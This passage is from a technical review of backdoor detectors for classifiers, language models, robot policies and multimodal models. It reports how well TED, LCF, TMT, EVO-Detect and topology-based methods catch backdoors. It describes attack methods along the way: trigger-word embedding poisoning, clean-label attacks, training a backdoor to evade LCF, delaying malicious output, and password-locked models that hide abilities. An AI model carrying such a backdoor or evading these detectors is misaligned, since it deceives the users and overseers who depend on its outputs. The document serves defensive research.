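The TED papers also do better than most in their choice of attacks. Across the literature, the five most common test attacks all date from 2021 or earlier, while the TED papers include SSDT and the Adap attacks. The networks they test are less varied. Le and colleagues used only ResNet-18, and the TED-LaST tests used two other networks from the ResNet family. Abad and colleagues found that a defence's results can change greatly between such networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

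None of the three papers tests a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to photos that already belong to the target class, without changing their labels. Abad and colleagues regard these attacks as more realistic because a person who checks the training labels finds nothing wrong. In their tests on CIFAR-100, one such attack, Narcissus, was among the hardest to stop. The defences that reduced its success rate the most also cut the classifier's accuracy on clean photos to below 10%.

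## Does tracking inputs through the layers work on language and multimodal models?

Besides access to the network's layers, TED needs a fixed list of classes, a predicted class for every input, and clean examples labelled with those classes. A text classifier can meet all three requirements. If a moderation filter labels each tweet "toxic" or "harmless", TED can look for the nearest toxic tweet in the reference set, just as it looks for the nearest dog image with an image classifier.

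A chatbot has no predicted class for TED to look for. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Treating the first token as the predicted class wouldn't help much, because a harmless answer and a malicious one may both begin with "The". A robot controller also has no predicted class, since its output is a series of movements described by numbers. TED++ has the same limitation, because Le and colleagues define it for a network with a fixed number of classes.

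Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ConfGuard* that defences built for classifiers work poorly on chatbots because chatbots generate text step by step and have a huge range of possible outputs. Their own detector uses the model's output rather than its layers. A model that has memorised an attacker's sentence gives each token in it a very high probability, so ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. It would probably miss a backdoor that changes the content of answers without producing a fixed text.

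*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) notes that researchers have tested many defences for language models only on text classification. TED's language tests also cover only text classification.

### TED on toxic tweets

Mo and colleagues tested TED on BERT networks trained to recognise toxic tweets. They recorded activations at the word-embedding layer, which turns each word into a vector, at the self-attention layers, which combine information from different words, and at the dense (linear) layers.

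Mo and colleagues also had TED record the ranks of the k nearest reference samples from the predicted class, with k between 0.5% and 2% of the reference set, instead of the rank of only the nearest one. They don't explain the change, but it makes sense with only two classes. If a layer carried no information about toxicity, the nearest tweet would still belong to the predicted class about half the time, so a malicious tweet would often get a rank of 1 by luck. Using several neighbours makes such misleading results less likely.

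Both attacks in the test change a single word vector and nothing else in the network. In embedding poisoning (EP), the attacker inserts a trigger word into training texts, gives those texts the target label, and trains only that word's vector. The data-free version (DFEP) does the same with sentences from a general collection of text, so the attacker needs no tweets.

| Attack | Detector | Malicious tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged |
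|---|---|---|---|
| EP | TED | 92.1% | 21.0% |
| EP | DAN | 93.4% | 30.1% |
| EP | STRIP | 95.0% | 66.1% |
| DFEP | TED | 94.5% | 19.0% |
| DFEP | DAN | 93.5% | 21.4% |
| DFEP | STRIP | 95.0% | 48.9% |

TED's figures are averages over four values of k, which made little difference. Its average AUROC was 0.929 for EP and 0.954 for DFEP.

TED clearly beat STRIP, which blends inputs and checks the network's confidence. Its lead over DAN, which measures standardised distances at every layer, is less certain. TED's individual false positive rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test on 200 harmless tweets. With 200 tweets, a rate of 19% has a standard error of almost 3 points, which is more than the gap between the two detectors' false positive rates on DFEP. The gap on EP is larger, but DAN also caught slightly more malicious tweets there.

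All three detectors raised far too many false alarms for everyday use. If one tweet in a thousand were malicious, about one in 230 of TED's alarms for EP would be real, compared with one in 51 at the 5% false positive rate typical of its image tests. Against SSDT, TED's AUROC was above 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photos. Only its AUROC on celebrity faces, 0.930, was as low as its results on tweets.

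The attacks on BERT were also simpler than SSDT. The trigger was one fixed word, and the attacks couldn't be source-specific because a two-class task has only one possible source class, the one that isn't the target. Mo and colleagues don't explain the weaker results. One possible reason is that a toxic tweet and a harmless one can share most of their words, so the early layers may carry less information about class than they do for images of trucks and dogs.

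### Replacing the class with a general idea of normal

Three detectors from 2026 follow an input's path through models that generate text or actions. None cites TED or includes it in its tests, so they are best treated as independent work on a similar idea. All three use a description of the model's normal behaviour instead of TED's labelled neighbours.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes the method closest to TED, a detector called LCF. LCF uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. It computes the change in activation from each layer to the next, δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ, and measures how far this is from the average change for 200 clean prompts. It then combines the distances from all layers into one score, taking into account which layers tend to vary together.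 This is similar to DAN without the class centres.

Min and colleagues tested LCF on four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and seven kinds of backdoor, which made the models refuse requests or write negative answers. On two of the models, LCF let through less than 1% of triggered prompts on average. The published averages for the other two are 1.3% and 4.2%, but each leaves out one backdoored version that misbehaved even on clean prompts. Including those versions raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%.

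LCF flagged between 12.5% and 15.7% of clean prompts, although its threshold was meant to reject 10%. It also needs clean reference prompts that resemble the ones the model will receive. A general set of instructions did not work as a reference for email or programming questions. TED's reference photos have to match the task too, but matching is harder for a chatbot because its users may ask about anything.

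An attacker can also train against LCF more directly than against TED. LCF's score changes smoothly with the activations, so Min and colleagues could add it to the training loss, which isn't possible with TED's ranks. When they gave the score the highest weight they tried, 76.5% of triggered prompts got past LCF in one attack, 16.5% in another and 4% in a third.

### TMT and robots on unfamiliar tasks

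*TMT* (2026) presents a detector for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A backdoored robot might pick up the wrong object even though each movement looks normal. A robot doing an unfamiliar but harmless task also behaves differently from before, so the detector must not flag every change in behavior as an attack.

TMT has two branches, both trained on harmless runs of the policy. The token branch learns what the activations entering the main network usually look like, given those from the previous moment. The transition branch learns how they change between layers. It predicts

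Δₗ = (Hₗ₊₁ − Hₗ) / σₗ

from Hₗ, where Hₗ contains the activations of all tokens at layer l and σₗ is a typical size for the change. A large prediction error means that the layer has processed the input in an unusual way. LCF compares every prompt with the same average change, while TMT expects a different change for each input. TMT raises an alarm if either branch's score is above its threshold.

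The main tests used a policy called OpenVLA-OFT in simulation. TMT learned from three household tasks and had to detect attacks on other tasks. The next table shows the share of complete runs in which TMT raised at least one alarm.

| Attack | Trigger | Effect | AUROC | Triggered runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch | The task fails | 1.000 | 100% | 0.57% |
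| GoBA | A particular box | The robot takes the box instead | 0.983 | 83.4% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | A red dot and the word "carefully" | The gripper opens | 1.000 | 73.6% | 0% |

These results are strong compared with those of the ten other detectors tested. The next-highest detection rate for GoBA was 42.9%, from a method that also flagged 42.9% of harmless runs. The AUROC of 1.000 for DropVLA suggests that most of the missed attacks were due to a badly placed threshold, which was also a problem for TED++.

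Testing the branches separately gives the best evidence here for following an input between layers.

| Attack | Token branch, familiar tasks | Token branch, new tasks | Transition branch, familiar tasks | Transition branch, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoBA | 95.4% | 0.6% | 88.8% | 83.4% |
| DropVLA | 100% | 15.2% | 72.0% | 73.6% |

The token branch almost stopped working on new tasks, while the transition branch lost little or no performance. Information about how a model processes its input seems to carry over to new situations much better than information about what the input looks like.

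However, the transition branch checks only one pair of neighbouring layers, and TMT can't choose that pair until it has a suspected attack, whereas TED can use the layers it needs from the start. The token branch must first flag a run on a familiar task. If the transition errors in that run are also unusual, TMT selects the pair of layers where they stand out most. The results on new tasks therefore apply to a defender who has already encountered the backdoor once.

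*TMT* also reports a test of GoBA on a real robot arm, with two tasks for training and two for evaluation. TMT caught every triggered run without a false alarm, but so did a general anomaly detector that used only the robot's physical state. The test therefore doesn't show that a defender needs to look inside the network.

### EVO-Detect and the first five tokens

*Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents EVO-Detect, a detector for multimodal language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. EVO-Detect tracks how attention in the last layer alone changes over the first five tokens of the answer, whereas TED tracks an input through the layers.

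At each token, EVO-Detect measures two things.

- **Attention:** how much weight the model gives to the image and to the text, how concentrated this weight is, and how much it changes from one token to the next.
- **Output:** how the probabilities for the next token change when the model receives only the image or only the text.

EVO-Detect compares the results with those of 64 clean samples. It also uses a second set of harmless but unusual samples, such as noisy images, and counts a deviation only if it is well above the deviations these samples produce.

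EVO-Detect screens fine-tuning data rather than live inputs. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, removes the samples that EVO-Detect flags, and trains again on the rest. Across four datasets and two models, backdoors worked on 98.7% of triggered inputs without filtering and on 3.3% with it. With the best earlier method, they worked on 44.4%. Performance on clean inputs was almost unchanged, at 74.4% compared with 74.9%.

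Tracking five tokens instead of only the first raised the F1 score for finding poisoned samples from 0.19–0.25 to 0.83–0.97, depending on the type of trigger. An attacker can respond by delaying the malicious part of the answer. When the delay was seven tokens and the trigger needed both an image and a text component, the backdoor still worked on 43.3% of triggered inputs after filtering. Tracking 12 tokens reduced this to 3.3%.

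A sample with only one part of a two-part trigger is harmless, and EVO-Detect gave such samples nearly the same scores as clean ones. Like TED, EVO-Detect seems to respond more to the backdoor's effect than to the trigger.

The method needs about four seconds per sample, which is acceptable for cleaning a dataset but slow for checking live requests.

### Persistent homology on language models

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) applies persistent homology, which tracks groups and loops of points, to six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

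In their main analysis, each point is the activation of a prompt's last token at one layer. They compared clouds of 4,096 clean prompts with clouds of 4,096 poisoned ones, most of which contained hidden instructions in a retrieved document rather than a backdoor trigger. The poisoned clouds were more spread out and generally had fewer, longer-lasting loops. A simple classifier using these properties identified every test cloud correctly. Fay and colleagues found similar differences in two models they had trained to hide their abilities until a prompt contained a password, which acts as a backdoor trigger.

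Unlike TED's rank, which describes where one input lies among labelled examples, this measure describes the shape of thousands of inputs together and needs no classes. It can't identify which prompt in a cloud is malicious. Fay and colleagues want to explain how attacks change a model's activations, and they point out that ordinary linear classifiers can already separate individual clean and poisoned prompts. On one of the models, the best of these classifiers was at least 99.5% accurate at each of the five layers they tested. But the classifiers are trained on examples of the attack, which TED's user doesn't have.

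A second analysis is closer to TED because it examines one prompt at a time. For each pair of layers, it plots every neuron's activation in one layer against that of the same-numbered neuron in the other, then measures the loops in the resulting cloud of points. In the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the patterns for clean prompts started out more complex and became simpler in later layers, while those for poisoned prompts started out simpler and became more complex. The difference grew sharply from about the twelfth of 32 layers. These results are averages over 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts, so they don't show how reliably the method could identify a single poisoned prompt.
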